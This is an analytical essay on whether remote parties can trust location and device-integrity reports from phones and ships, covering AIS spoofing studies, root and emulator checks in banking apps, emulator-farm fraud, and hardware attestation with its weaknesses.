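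None of this helps if a phone misreports its receiver's output. The app may send the bank a position marked "authenticated by Galileo", but an owner who can change the position can change the mark too. Sending the signed navigation data as well wouldn't solve the problem, because a satellite broadcasts the same message to everyone within range, and the message doesn't include the receiver's location.

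### Evidence from ships

Ships provide an unusually large record of false positions. International rules require vessels above 300 gross tons, and all passenger ships, to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity and the position its satellite receiver calculates. Researchers can collect these broadcasts and look for positions that can't be true.

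Raymaker and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, studied more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its recent movement. It flagged a position report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or put the ship on land. They counted an episode when the software flagged at least 70% of a ship's reports over 30 minutes. For each episode, they drew a line between the ship's last normal position and its next normal one, then looked for places where lines from different ships crossed.

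They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, and 31 zones where the episodes clustered. They consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 zones and suggestive in the other 9. Outside reports support the evidence in 13 of the 22 strong zones, and in the rest it rests on the pattern of the ships' movements.

In one zone, dozens of ships off Israel and Gaza suddenly reported positions near Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. A single such report could be a fault or a lie by the ship's owner. But owners lying independently would have had no reason to choose the same airport, so a single source of false GPS signals is a much more likely explanation. Coordinated lying is also unlikely, because the median zone included ships from 30 flag states. The jumps coincided with escalations in the Gaza war, so Raymaker and colleagues suspect that air defences sent the signals, although AIS data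 can't confirm the sender.

Because different people control the ships, their agreement is stronger evidence than ten matching readings from one phone. But it is evidence of interference, and doesn't show where any of the ships were.

In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to AIS data they collected from a different source between mid-December 2025 and mid-February 2026. They looked for impossible jumps in reported position and kept only those in which at least two ships from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, jumped to points no more than about 10 metres apart. They found repeated cases in the Baltic, the Black Sea, Murmansk and Haifa, and a rare one in Moscow, apparently involving boats on the river. A year after the Georgia Tech data, the reported positions of ships in Haifa's harbour were still jumping to the airport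 in Jordan.

Their method also flagged many events around Amsterdam that were probably not spoofing. One common error in AIS data makes a ship appear to jump back to the port it left. When this happens to several ships from the same port, they all appear in the same place, so the method flags them. The ships have different owners, but their reports travel through some of the same equipment, and a fault there can give them all the same false position.

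On 31 December 2024, almost 200 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico seemed to jump directly north, south, east or west, some over thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech treat these uniform directions as a sign of spoofing. Winkel and colleagues discard such jumps because an error in transmitting or decoding a single coordinate can cause them. The Georgia Tech team found the same pattern in a public American dataset, which makes a fault at one data supplier less likely. But only 13 ships in the main dataset and 10 in the public one met the team's strict definition of an episode.

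The evidence from the Red Sea is stronger. In January 2025, the reported positions of the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 ships near it jumped to a straight false track off Port Sudan. In May, before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground, its reported positions fell on the same line, and the latitude matched to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. According to Georgia Tech, the false positions disoriented the crew, and the salvage took more than five weeks.

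To test for false alarms, Raymaker and colleagues ran their method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the median port and never more than 1%. They couldn't measure how much spoofing they missed, because nobody has reliable records of the true positions of so many ships. They describe their results as a lower bound, which seems right for spoofing in general, though some of the 22 zones may have other causes.

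### One ship that lies

Both studies are much less useful against a single dishonest ship. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the European Union and Britain sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, broadcast positions on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route showed nothing similar, so Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the tanker was falsifying its own broadcasts. They call this self-spoofing, which they define as a ship sending false AIS messages while its GPS receiver works correctly.

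A sanctioned ship that switches off its transponder leaves a gap in its tracking record, which insurers and ports treat as a warning sign. Broadcasting a false position avoids the gap. It can fool regulators and commodity traders who follow the ship from far away, though not people in the harbour who can see it. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably broadcast false positions, depending on how strict the definition is.

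The *Hyperion* was easy to notice because its reported course crossed land. A false course over water at an ordinary speed might not break any of the rules. Both methods of finding spoofing zones also require anomalies from several ships, so they exclude even an obvious anomaly if only one ship shows it. This requirement filters out many faulty transponders, but it also filters out single ships that falsify their positions.

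Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, describe two problems that can look like a false position. Two ships that broadcast the same identity number look like one ship that leaps back and forth, and a relay that resends old messages can make a ship seem to move backwards. An isolated case of either problem may be impossible to tell from a false position using AIS alone, so they exclude such cases. In about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters, they found 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 in which ships stopped reporting in a way consistent with jamming.

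To catch a single ship that carefully fakes its position, a verifier needs a reading that the ship doesn't supply, such as a radar track. More AIS messages from the same ship would mostly repeat the same false information.

### Proofs about coordinates

Some systems ask a phone for a zero-knowledge proof about its location instead of its coordinates. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a customer could prove to a shop that their phone's reported coordinates are within 50 metres of it without revealing the coordinates. This protects the customer's privacy, but it doesn't prove that the reported coordinates are the phone's real location.

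If we measure x and y in metres from the shop, the proof shows that the customer's phone used some pair of numbers for which

x² + y² ≤ 50²

Suppose the phone uses x = 10 and y = 20. Then x² + y² = 500, which is less than 2,500, so the proof is valid. It would be just as valid if the customer were in another country and the phone's software had made up the two numbers, because the proof establishes only that the point (10, 20) is within 50 metres of the shop.

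Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, places "sensor truth", meaning whether the device was really at the position it reported, outside the proof system. The target's coordinates are public, so an owner who can choose the device's input can enter them and produce a valid proof without ever having been there. A valid proof therefore adds no evidence about where that owner is.

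The proof can still prevent other kinds of cheating. Ootani studies apps that unlock digital content at particular places. Someone might reuse a proof for one item to unlock another at the same spot. Including the item's identity and the current session in the statement being proved stops this, and in Ootani's tests it added no measurable time to computing the proof. But someone who makes up coordinates can still compute a new proof.

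Ootani suggests hardware attestation for stronger guarantees about the coordinates themselves. The proof could then also show that a protected device had signed them, which would make it harder for an owner to type in a false position. But if a false radio signal had already made the coordinates wrong, the signature wouldn't correct them.

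## What do an app's own checks for emulators and rooted phones prove?

Before a bank considers whether a reported location is true, it wants to know whether the report came from a real phone and whether anyone has altered that phone's software. The bank's server can't examine the phone directly, so the banking app usually runs checks on the phone and sends the results to the server.

Emulators matter to a bank mainly because they let one thief imitate many phones. A bank may treat a phone it has seen before as a sign that the right customer is logging in. A thief with passwords for 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 real handsets to imitate those customers' phones, but could imitate them all with emulators on a few computers. Rooting matters because it lets the owner falsify the phone's model name, list of installed software and location.

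*Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*, a 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, alleges that two men sold hacked smartphones and location-faking apps to more than 800 drivers. If so, the drivers were presumably using their own accounts, so checking their identities would not have exposed the false locations.

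Checks for emulators and rooted phones are now common. Suo, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *ARAP*, searched 117,171 Android apps for them. Among apps that antivirus scanners considered clean, the share with a root check rose from 32.8% in 2016 to 67.7% in 2023. By then 95.7% had some check for emulators or similar virtual environments. These figures don't measure how often the checks are right.

### Checking a system from inside

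An emulator check looks for things that would be odd on a real phone, such as missing hardware or a generic identity. *On Root Detection Strategies for Android Devices* (Bialon, 2020) says the common root checks look for apps used to root phones, tools that don't belong on an ordinary phone, and system folders with unusually loose permissions.

Most of these checks depend on the operating system. To check for a rooting app, for example, a banking app requests information about the installed software, compares it with a list of known rooting apps, and sends the result to the bank. On a rooted phone, the owner controls the operating system. If it returns a false answer that hides the rooting app, the banking app will send the bank a clean result even though it is working as its developers intended.

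The app also has less control over the device than the software it is looking for. Android isolates apps from each other for security, so an ordinary app can't inspect other programs closely. Bialon points out that it would need elevated permissions to do so.

Bialon concludes that all root checks share a limit. A check that finds evidence of rooting can report that the phone is rooted, but if it finds nothing, the phone may still be rooted in a way the check can't recognise. Software that hides rooting covers only the traces its developers thought of, so developers of checks look for other traces, and the developers of the hiding software respond. Even a positive result can be less definite than Bialon's summary suggests. An installed rooting app shows that someone probably meant to root the phone, but doesn't show that they succeeded.

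*Device and Application Integrity*, guidance from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that unrooted phones are the safest for financial transactions because the security of an operating system can be difficult or impossible to assess once someone has replaced or exploited it. But an app that checks for rooting has to make that assessment from inside the same operating system. The ITU recommends that apps use the phone platform's own services for this check, and that the server also verify the app's code.

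*Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often the checks fail in practice. In its tests, 36 of 83 Asian banking apps (43%) kept running in a controlled environment like the one that a known strain of malware uses to hide from the apps' checks. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells protection against such malware, so the study isn't fully independent. The owner of an infected phone is a victim, but the bank faces the same problem as with a dishonest owner, because an adversary's software controls what the app can detect.

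Bialon also tried to detect rooting from outside the phone. A laptop joined the phone's wireless hotspot and timed its replies to 100 routine network requests, in three runs. An unmodified Samsung Galaxy S5 took about 6 milliseconds on average, and a rooted one took 13 to 16. The rooted phone's times varied so much that a few very slow replies could account for the difference. Bialon found no significant difference on a Huawei and an HTC model. The result therefore doesn't give a bank a usable test, and a bank's server is not normally connected to its customers' hotspots.

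### The emulator farms of 2020

In December 2020, IBM reported that its fraud-detection business, Trusteer, had found a gang using emulators to steal from banks in Europe and the United States. In some cases the gang used about 20 emulators to imitate more than 16,000 phones, with one emulator imitating more than 8,000. The gang took millions of dollars from each bank within days, then shut the operation down and prepared for the next attack.

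The thieves already had the customers' usernames and passwords. They also had details of the customers' phones, which IBM thought had probably come from malware or phishing, so they could make a login appear to come from the customer's own phone in the customer's own country. When a bank texted a code to confirm a payment, the thieves could often supply that too. The password, familiar phone, plausible location and texted code were therefore not four separate pieces of evidence, because one gang could produce them all. The code came closest to an independent check because the bank sent it to the customer's number, but the thieves had some way to read the messages.

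The gang also monitored how the banks' systems responded during the attacks, so that it could change tactics or stop if something seemed wrong. In later attacks, IBM saw that the gang had corrected earlier mistakes.

*The New Frontier of Fraud* (Hillman and Maybruch, 2020) describes how Trusteer caught what was probably part of the same wave of attacks. The thieves used more than 15 emulated devices to enter over 6,000 accounts at a large retail bank and attempted thousands of fraudulent transactions. Trusteer's evidence included signs of emulation, signs that someone had tricked the customers, suspicious transaction patterns, and financial losses. The thieves could falsify what the bank learned about the phones, but they couldn't steal the money without creating transactions in the bank's own records.

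Trusteer was ready for this attack partly because of a false alarm a few months earlier. It had found a few personal computers running emulators that accessed customers' accounts over tens of thousands of sessions. Single devices were entering thousands of accounts, some device details made no sense for a real phone, and someone was trying to hide the devices' true characteristics or location. Trusteer still wasn't sure this was theft and investigated with the bank. The operator turned out to be a financial service collecting account balances with the account holders' consent, although its methods broke the bank's terms.

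Hillman and Maybruch list emulation as a red flag because "legitimate users do not use emulators to run their banking apps." That is probably true of nearly all individual customers, but in their own example, the operators ran emulators on behalf of customers who had agreed to it. The technical signs were much the same in both operations, and only an investigation in one case and missing money in the other established what the operators were doing.

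They also write that Trusteer's system raised alerts on more than 99% of the thieves' emulator sessions. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it can only cover sessions that Trusteer eventually linked to the attack. They give no false-positive rate, and the strength of an alert as evidence depends heavily on that rate. If the system also raised alerts on 0.1% of honest sessions, the likelihood ratio of an alert would be 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If it raised them on 5%, the ratio would be about 20.

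### Why banks keep the checks

The gang had to write its own software, collect data from thousands of phones and rehearse before it could attack by imitating its victims' phones. IBM considered this level of automation uncommon in cybercrime. Someone with a stolen password and an ordinary emulator would have been much easier to catch. Many thieves are careless or unskilled, so even a check that a skilled gang can evade will stop some fraud.

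But most of the work of evading a check comes at the start, and once the software exists, imitating one more phone takes little effort. IBM had also seen criminals offering this kind of operation as a service, including to buyers without the skills to run it. The checks are therefore probably more effective against a thief with ten stolen passwords than against a gang with ten thousand, and they become less effective against the thief once he can buy the gang's methods.

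Large operations are vulnerable because they repeat their mistakes. If an emulator gets one detail of a phone wrong, the same error may appear in thousands of sessions, and a bank that notices it once can search for it in the rest. Someone who alters one phone to deceive a bank about one account leaves it much less to compare.

### Modified phones and honest owners

A positive result shows, at best, that someone has modified the phone. Even a perfect root check would leave it mostly unclear whether the owner is lying to the bank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 1,000,000 honest customers, 1% of whom use rooted phones, and 500 fraudsters, all of whom use them. A perfect check would flag 10,500 phones, and 10,000 of them, or about 95%, would belong to honest customers.

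Under the State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 77/2025/TT-NHNN* (2025), mobile banking apps must close or suspend operation if they detect a rooted phone, an emulator or an altered copy of the app, regardless of who owns the phone. They must do the same if the phone's bootloader is unlocked or if a mode that lets a computer communicate directly with the phone is switched on. The rule took effect on 1 March 2026, and The Saigon Times' *Banks block high-risk devices from digital platforms starting today* (2026) reports that major lenders including Vietcombank and Agribank told customers their apps would enforce it.

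App developers use that last mode for ordinary work. Techcombank, another Vietnamese bank, told customers to turn it off, which is only a small nuisance. Other owners can't comply so easily. Some may have bought their phones already rooted or jailbroken (jailbreaking is the iPhone equivalent of rooting), since Hai Phong News (2026) describes such phones as commonly associated with grey-market imports. Security researchers also modify phones. Suo and colleagues, for example, used a customised version of Android to observe how apps behave, and a banking app that follows the Vietnamese rule would probably refuse to run on it. People who install an alternative operating system for privacy can have the same trouble.

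The rule can be reasonable even if most of these owners are honest, because a rooted phone may be easier for malware to attack and a bank might refuse it to protect the customer. But the app has to detect the modification and then close itself, so an owner who can falsify the detection can keep using it. The rule therefore most affects owners who don't hide their modifications. It also requires the app to tell the customer why it is closing. An honest customer needs that information to fix the problem, but a dishonest customer also learns from it that the check worked.

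Some banking apps also check for accessibility services, the Android features that let software read the screen aloud or operate the phone for someone with a disability. Malware can use the same permissions to record a password. In a help document for customers in Singapore, HSBC says that its Android app will close if it detects that such permissions are on, and that owners of some phones may also have to turn off the screen reader. A blind customer who relies on the screen reader may then be unable to use the app. The check correctly detects that the permission is on, but it can't distinguish a screen reader from malware.

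Security software can cause the same trouble. Trend Micro's *Why Can’t I Log In to the HSBC Banking App* explains that its filter for unsafe websites uses the accessibility feature, so customers have to switch the filter off to log in. Tech Newsday's *HSBC blocks customers using sideloaded Bitwarden from mobile banking app* (2026) reports that HSBC's app locked out some customers in Britain who had installed Bitwarden, a widely used password manager, from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. One of them was Neil Brown, a member of F-Droid's board. Bitwarden is also available from Google's official store, so these customers had trouble because of where they got it.

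A more precise check could avoid some of these mistakes. Google offers app developers a warning about other software that may be viewing or controlling the screen, and the warning excludes accessibility apps that Google has verified. There seem to be no independent measurements of how often such checks still lock out honest customers. A bank could estimate this rate for its own app by following up with a random sample of the customers it refuses, including those who never complain.

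## Does a signature from the hardware turn a report into evidence?

An app's own root check relies on an operating system that the phone's owner may control. Attestation moves part of the check into hardware that the operating system can't alter. The hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the phone and the software the phone started. The bank checks the signature on its own server. As long as the owner can't extract the key or change the hardware's record, someone with a rooted phone can't pass the check just by editing the report.

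### From challenge to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for this process. It is RFC 9334, part of a series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards and technical guidance. The device that makes a statement about itself, here the phone, is the "attester", and the statement is its "evidence". A "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to allow a payment. The bank is always the relying party, and it is also the verifier only if it appraises the evidence itself.

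The exchange starts with a challenge, a random number that the bank's server has never used before. The phone has to include this number in its signed answer, so the owner can't reuse an answer from before they rooted the phone. In its documentation for SafetyNet, an attestation service it has since discontinued, Google advised developers to derive part of the number from the transaction details so that an answer for one purchase couldn't be used for another.

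The phone also has to measure its software, which it usually does as it starts. In one of the RFC's examples, code in read-only memory fingerprints the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then fingerprints the operating system's core before starting it. Each layer measures the next, and no layer should be able to change the record about itself. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the bank has to rely on somebody's assurance about it, usually the manufacturer's. Birkholz and colleagues call a component like this a root of trust.

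The protected hardware then signs the result:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge and measurements)

Tracker 17 and its server shared one secret key, but here the phone keeps the private key and the bank needs only the matching public key. Since anyone can create a pair of keys, the phone also sends a chain of certificates to show where its key came from. The public key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next, and the chain must begin with a root certificate that the bank already trusts. On most Android phones, that root belongs to Google. The bank also checks whether Google has revoked any certificate in the chain, for example because a key has leaked.

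Finally, the bank compares the signed contents with what it expected and decides what to do. Google's developer guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against validating the chain on the phone itself, because a compromised system could approve a chain it should reject.

A bank can do all of this itself with Android key attestation, or leave most of it to Play Integrity, the service that replaced SafetyNet. With Play Integrity, the phone sends its evidence to Google, which appraises it and returns a signed verdict that the app passes to the bank. The RFC compares this kind of arrangement to a passport. A government examines someone's documents once, and border officers then accept the passport without seeing those documents.

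The challenge shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have collected the signed information long before, and that its state can change immediately afterwards. Google describes attestation as a statement about "the booted state of the device". If malware takes over a phone an hour after it starts with genuine software, the phone might still produce a valid attestation.

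### What a passing result means

According to Google's guide, if a valid chain begins with Google's root and Google has revoked nothing in it, a bank learns that the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure and that the key has the properties listed in the certificate. These can include the state in which the phone started and the identity of the app that created the key.

Some older phones produce a very similar certificate using only software. They sign it with a key from Android's published source code, so a liar can produce a valid signature as easily as an honest owner can, and the signature's likelihood ratio is about 1. A bank therefore has to check whose root certificate the chain leads to, as well as whether the signatures are valid.

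Play Integrity sorts phones into levels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes the rules that have applied to phones running those versions since May 2025.

| Result | What the phone needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | A physical Android device with key attestation | The owner may have rooted it, or it may be answering for a virtual phone |
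| Device integrity | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's operating system | It may lack recent security updates |
| Strong integrity | Device integrity, plus security updates within the past year | It may have flaws that no update has fixed |

A separate result tells the bank whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises.

None of these results shows that the phone is where it reports being. Google's SafetyNet documentation listed "GPS emulation status" among the things the service was not meant to report, and Play Integrity's results don't cover it either. A false satellite signal doesn't alter the phone's software, so a phone that receives one can still pass. Android's mock-location feature is part of the ordinary system, so a phone using it can also pass. A pass also doesn't show that the user is honest. A thief with a stolen password can log in from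 a new, unmodified phone and get the strongest result.

Attestation can still be useful evidence about location, because it rules out some of the easiest ways to lie. Suppose a bank asks for an attestation with each of 10,000 location reports, 200 of which are false (these numbers are invented). Of the 9,800 honest users' phones, 90% pass, and the rest fail because they are old, modified or faulty. Only 15% of the liars' phones pass, perhaps because those liars transmit false satellite signals or have an accomplice carry the phone.

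The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.15 / 0.90, or 1/6, so a pass lowers the chance of a lie from 2% to about 0.3%. In the earlier example, a clean result from the app's own check lowered it only to 1.2%. About 85% of the phones that fail (980 of 1,150) are honest.

If every liar switched to using an unmodified phone and false satellite signals, a pass would still correctly show that the phone was unmodified, but it would no longer be evidence for the location. The bank would have forced liars to use a more expensive method, which might be enough to stop fraud over small sums.

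### Signing the reading itself

A more ambitious approach is to have the hardware sign the sensor's reading as well as the description of the software. Saroiu and Wolman (2010), in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, argued that when anyone can fake readings, developers are discouraged from building apps whose users have a reason to lie. They proposed two designs, both using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The more secure design also needs other special hardware.

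Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built a version for GPS in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012). Part of the system runs isolated from the ordinary operating system, takes the reading and signs it. A server that receives the reading can check the signature, then ask for an attestation of the software that produced the reading. This removes the step at which a rooted phone could replace the coordinates before an app received them.

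The signature has to cover more than the coordinates. Liu and colleagues note that some GPS devices have a simulated mode in which they report a position other than their own. If the signed message doesn't include the mode, a server could mistake a simulation for a measurement. They therefore require the signature to cover any settings that affect how to interpret the reading:

signature = Sign(private key, reading and sensor settings)

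For a camera, the settings would include exposure and flash. Honest editing is also a problem, since even cropping a photo invalidates the signature on the original. Liu and colleagues would let software crop a photo if that software also ran in a protected environment, where malware couldn't change what it did.

A similar design could stop an owner from adding a false "authenticated by Galileo" mark to a made-up position, because protected hardware would sign the position and the mark together. But the hardware would also sign a wrong position that the receiver calculated from rebroadcast signals.

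Liu and colleagues say their system cannot prevent someone from deceiving a sensor by manipulating its surroundings. Their example is a lighter held next to a temperature sensor. The sensor correctly measures the hot air around it, and the hardware correctly signs the measurement, but the room may be cold. Similarly, a trusted camera can take an authentic picture of a screen. To detect this, the verifier needs other information about the room or the scene.

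Signed readings also create a privacy problem, because the signature can identify the device and the reading can reveal where its owner is. Liu and colleagues included an option that adds a small random error to the coordinates before signing them. They found that some apps would work just as well with the error. A bank that only needs to know which country a customer is in could probably accept the error, but a shop checking whether someone is at the counter might not.

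### Leaked keys

A signature is evidence about a phone only if the signing key is inside that phone. Factories have traditionally put attestation keys into Android phones. *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, which makes software that checks attestations, explains that some manufacturers have failed to protect these keys. Someone with a copy of a leaked key can make a modified device produce attestations that look genuine. The bank will do all its calculations correctly but wrongly assume that only the original hardware has the key.

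Leaks are especially hard to handle because manufacturers give the same factory key to a large group of phones. They do this because a permanent key unique to each phone would let banks and other companies track its owner from one app to another. When a shared key leaks, Google has to either leave it valid or revoke it for every phone in the group.

Suppose 50,000 phones with honest owners share a key, and 100 cheats have copies of it. If Google revokes the key, the honest owners' phones will fail the check along with the cheats' devices. A bank that treated failure as a sign of fraud would be wrong in 99.8% of cases. If Google leaves the key valid, everyone will keep passing, including the cheats and anyone else who gets a copy.

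Google says it usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if it can first securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. Revocation helps a bank only if the bank checks the revocation list.

A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys matter most when people modify their own phones and want an app to accept them. Large fraud campaigns would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and phishing is often cheaper. This seems plausible, but the company sells attestation services and gives no figures for how much fraud involves leaked keys.

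### Genuine hardware that answers for something else

An attacker can also leave the key inside a genuine device and have that device answer in place of the one being checked. Parno (2008) named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. In Parno's example, Alice wants to know whether her computer is free of malware, so she asks its TPM for an attestation. Malware on the computer forwards her request to another machine, which has a genuine TPM and runs approved software. That machine returns an attestation with a valid signature, and Alice wrongly concludes that her own computer is safe.

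Alice's challenge doesn't help, because the other machine signs the new number like any other. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help either, since it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, and Alice needs to know that the key belongs to the TPM in front of her.

Timing the answer isn't enough to detect the forwarding. Parno found that TPMs at that time took half a second or more to sign, with a lot of variation, and that light could circle the Earth about four times while an average chip computed one signature. Cutting the computer off from the network isn't enough either, because an adversary who physically possesses the other machine might extract its key and give the malware a copy in advance.

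Parno considered printing a fingerprint of the chip's key on the computer's case, so Alice could compare it with the answer. This requires the manufacturer's help and assumes nobody has replaced the label. A bank can't make this comparison because it can't see the case.

Google acknowledges the same weakness in the basic result, which doesn't rule out that a phone is acting as a proxy for a virtual one. Google doesn't repeat this warning for the stronger results. A locked bootloader and certified system presumably make it harder to use a phone to answer checks for other devices, but they don't prevent somebody from lending or selling a genuine phone.

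Attestation would still have complicated the emulator thefts that IBM reported in 2020. Emulators don't have hardware keys whose certificates chain to Google's root, so the thieves would have needed genuine phones or leaked keys. If they had used a few genuine phones to supply attestations for thousands of emulated ones, the genuine phones would have made an unusual number of requests. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* describes an optional signal for this kind of activity.

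### Attacks on the hardware

The owner of a phone can also attack the hardware directly, with as much time and privacy as they like. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from ordinary separation between programs to specialised chips that resist someone who opens them, disturbs their power supply or studies their electrical activity. A bank that knows only that "the hardware" signed something doesn't know how hard it would have been to extract the signing key.

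Parno explains that manufacturers kept TPMs cheap partly by protecting them only against attacks from software. Liu and colleagues likewise exclude physical tampering with the chip from their system's guarantees. A TPM can therefore be a good defence against malware on an honest person's computer but a poor one against a determined owner, even though the signature looks the same in both cases.

If extracting a key requires a laboratory and several weeks, a thief is unlikely to do it to steal $200 from one account. Extracting the key might be worthwhile if it would work for thousands of accounts, or if a false report concerned a $10 million shipment. The manufacturer chooses the level of protection before it knows how the device will be used.

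### Replacing the factory keys

Google's main fix is remote key provisioning. The factory registers a public key for each phone but no longer loads an attestation key into it. The phone later proves its identity to Google over the internet and receives short-lived certificates for its attestation keys. Google says this prevents the kind of leak that affected factory keys and lets it revoke a single phone's certificates without affecting others.

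Giving each phone separate keys could have brought back the privacy problem that shared keys solved. Android Developers Blog (2022), Google's announcement of the system, explains that the server checking a phone's identity does not see its attestation keys. Google says it therefore can't link those keys to a particular phone. The phone's owner has to trust Google to keep the identity check separate from the keys.

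The change will take years to reach every phone. Google's guide says remote provisioning was optional for Android 15 and is the only method on phones that launch with Android 16. Many older phones still have factory keys.

Google also replaced its root certificate in 2026. According to its guide, the new root would start signing certificate chains on 1 February and be the only root for remotely provisioned phones by 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for people who manage company phones, confirms that the switch has taken place. Any server that still trusts only the old root now rejects honest people with remotely provisioned phones.

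Older phones can't switch to the new root, so servers have to keep accepting the old one, and a leaked factory key that leads to it will work until Google revokes it. But a chain from the new root should come from a remotely provisioned phone, so a bank that receives one has less reason to worry about a leaked factory key. The bank could ask for another form of confirmation when a chain comes from the old root and the payment is large.

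### How many apps use it

Attestation can help a bank only if the bank requests it. For *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) collected 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched their files for text left by the attestation frameworks SafetyNet and Play Integrity. They first built sample apps to find text that remained after a developer had disguised the code. About 90% of the collected apps contained neither framework. The share ranged from 86.7% for popular apps to 95.0% for games.

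Of 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, 1,326 had signs of SafetyNet or Play Integrity. Of those 1,326, 75.8% (about 8% of all the banking apps) referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. Another 2.5% of all the banking apps referred to Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the apps that still referred only to SafetyNet either didn't rely on it for anything essential or let customers continue when the check failed. If customers could carry on as usual after the shutdown, the check probably hadn't been stopping many thieves.

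Government apps were also slow to change. MacDonald and Herwig found that only 9 of 814 had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, while 90 still referred to SafetyNet alone. More than half of the government apps had gone over two and a half years without an update.

Searching files in this way can overstate how many apps use attestation. Of the 7,323 apps the researchers found to contain Play Integrity's code, 1,042 had no code that called it. In 2,393 apps, it appeared only in components from other companies, such as a login or advertising library, and might protect those companies' servers more than the app's. The researchers also couldn't see whether any server checked the answers.

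The method can understate use as well. It didn't check for attestation services from Samsung, Huawei or Xiaomi, or for apps that use Android key attestation directly. The study also counts each bank's app once, whether the bank has a thousand customers or ten million. Larger apps seem more likely to use Play Integrity, so Play Integrity probably covers a larger share of customers than of apps.

Google promotes Play Integrity by saying that apps using its features see 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. Android Developers Blog (2024) gives the same figure. Google doesn't explain how it defined or measured unauthorised usage, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference Play Integrity caused.

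Suppose apps from careful developers have 2% unauthorised usage and apps from careless developers have 10%, whether or not they use Play Integrity. If only the careful developers adopt it, their apps will have 80% less unauthorised usage than the others, even though Play Integrity has no effect.

Something like this probably accounts for part of Google's figure, because apps that use Play Integrity also differ from other apps in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found root checks in 86.0% of banking apps with Play Integrity but only 51.6% of those without it. A better test would have similar apps introduce Play Integrity at randomly chosen times. Google could also compare the same apps before and after they began enforcing Play Integrity's results, although fraud can change for other reasons.

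### Secure systems that fail the test

GrapheneOS is an alternative version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, with extra security protections. Many of its users can't pass the device-integrity check, however carefully they maintain their phones, because Google hasn't certified the operating system. The GrapheneOS project argues that apps that require this check enforce Google's business interests rather than security. It says GrapheneOS is excluded because it doesn't license Google's apps and services.

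The GrapheneOS project wants banks to use Android key attestation directly. The phone's hardware signs a fingerprint of the key used to verify its operating system, and the project publishes the fingerprints of its keys for each supported model. A bank that added these to its list of approved systems would accept an unmodified copy of GrapheneOS and still reject an altered system.

Google says any Android developer can use key attestation, so a bank can check a phone's hardware-signed report without limiting itself to Google-certified systems. GrapheneOS claims to be more secure than the systems banks accept, and a bank would need to judge this independently. But failing the device-integrity check is poor evidence against that claim, because Google requires a certified system and never assesses how well GrapheneOS protects the phone.

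Google responds partly that developers decide what to do with the results. Play Integrity doesn't block anyone itself, and Google suggests that an app could ask for additional confirmation from less trusted phones. Besides being licensed, a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and comes with Google's malware protection.

Play Integrity is also easier for developers to use. Google handles differences between manufacturers and problems with keys, and developers who used the service didn't have to do anything when the root certificate changed. A bank that follows GrapheneOS's advice has to maintain its own checks and add fingerprints for new phones. A small bank with few GrapheneOS customers may not think this work is worthwhile, even if it has no interest in protecting Google's business.

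That convenience makes the bank dependent on Google's servers and on Google's criteria for an acceptable phone. It can also lead developers to demand more than they need. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a security researcher's finding that the social network X had begun requiring strong integrity for Android logins. Strong integrity requires recent security updates, and Google estimated that this rule would cut the number of strong results by about 14.5%. Many of the phones affected are probably just old. Refusing them might be reasonable for a large bank transfer but is harder to justify for reading posts.

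### Whose root of trust?

In Parno's example, Alice wants to know whether she can trust her own computer, and she benefits if its hardware can expose malware that would otherwise deceive her. When a bank asks for an attestation, it treats the owner as a possible adversary, so the hardware has to store a secret that the owner can't read. The same chip can do both jobs, but an owner may reasonably object to the second.

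The bank has to trust the chip's designer, the phone's manufacturer and Google. This is probably sensible when it wants to know whether a customer has altered a phone, since these companies have little to gain from helping one customer cheat. It would be much less sensible if the manufacturer were the one making the report. A company that makes its own trackers and holds their signing keys could produce a false report with a valid signature, and attestation would not protect its customers against that.

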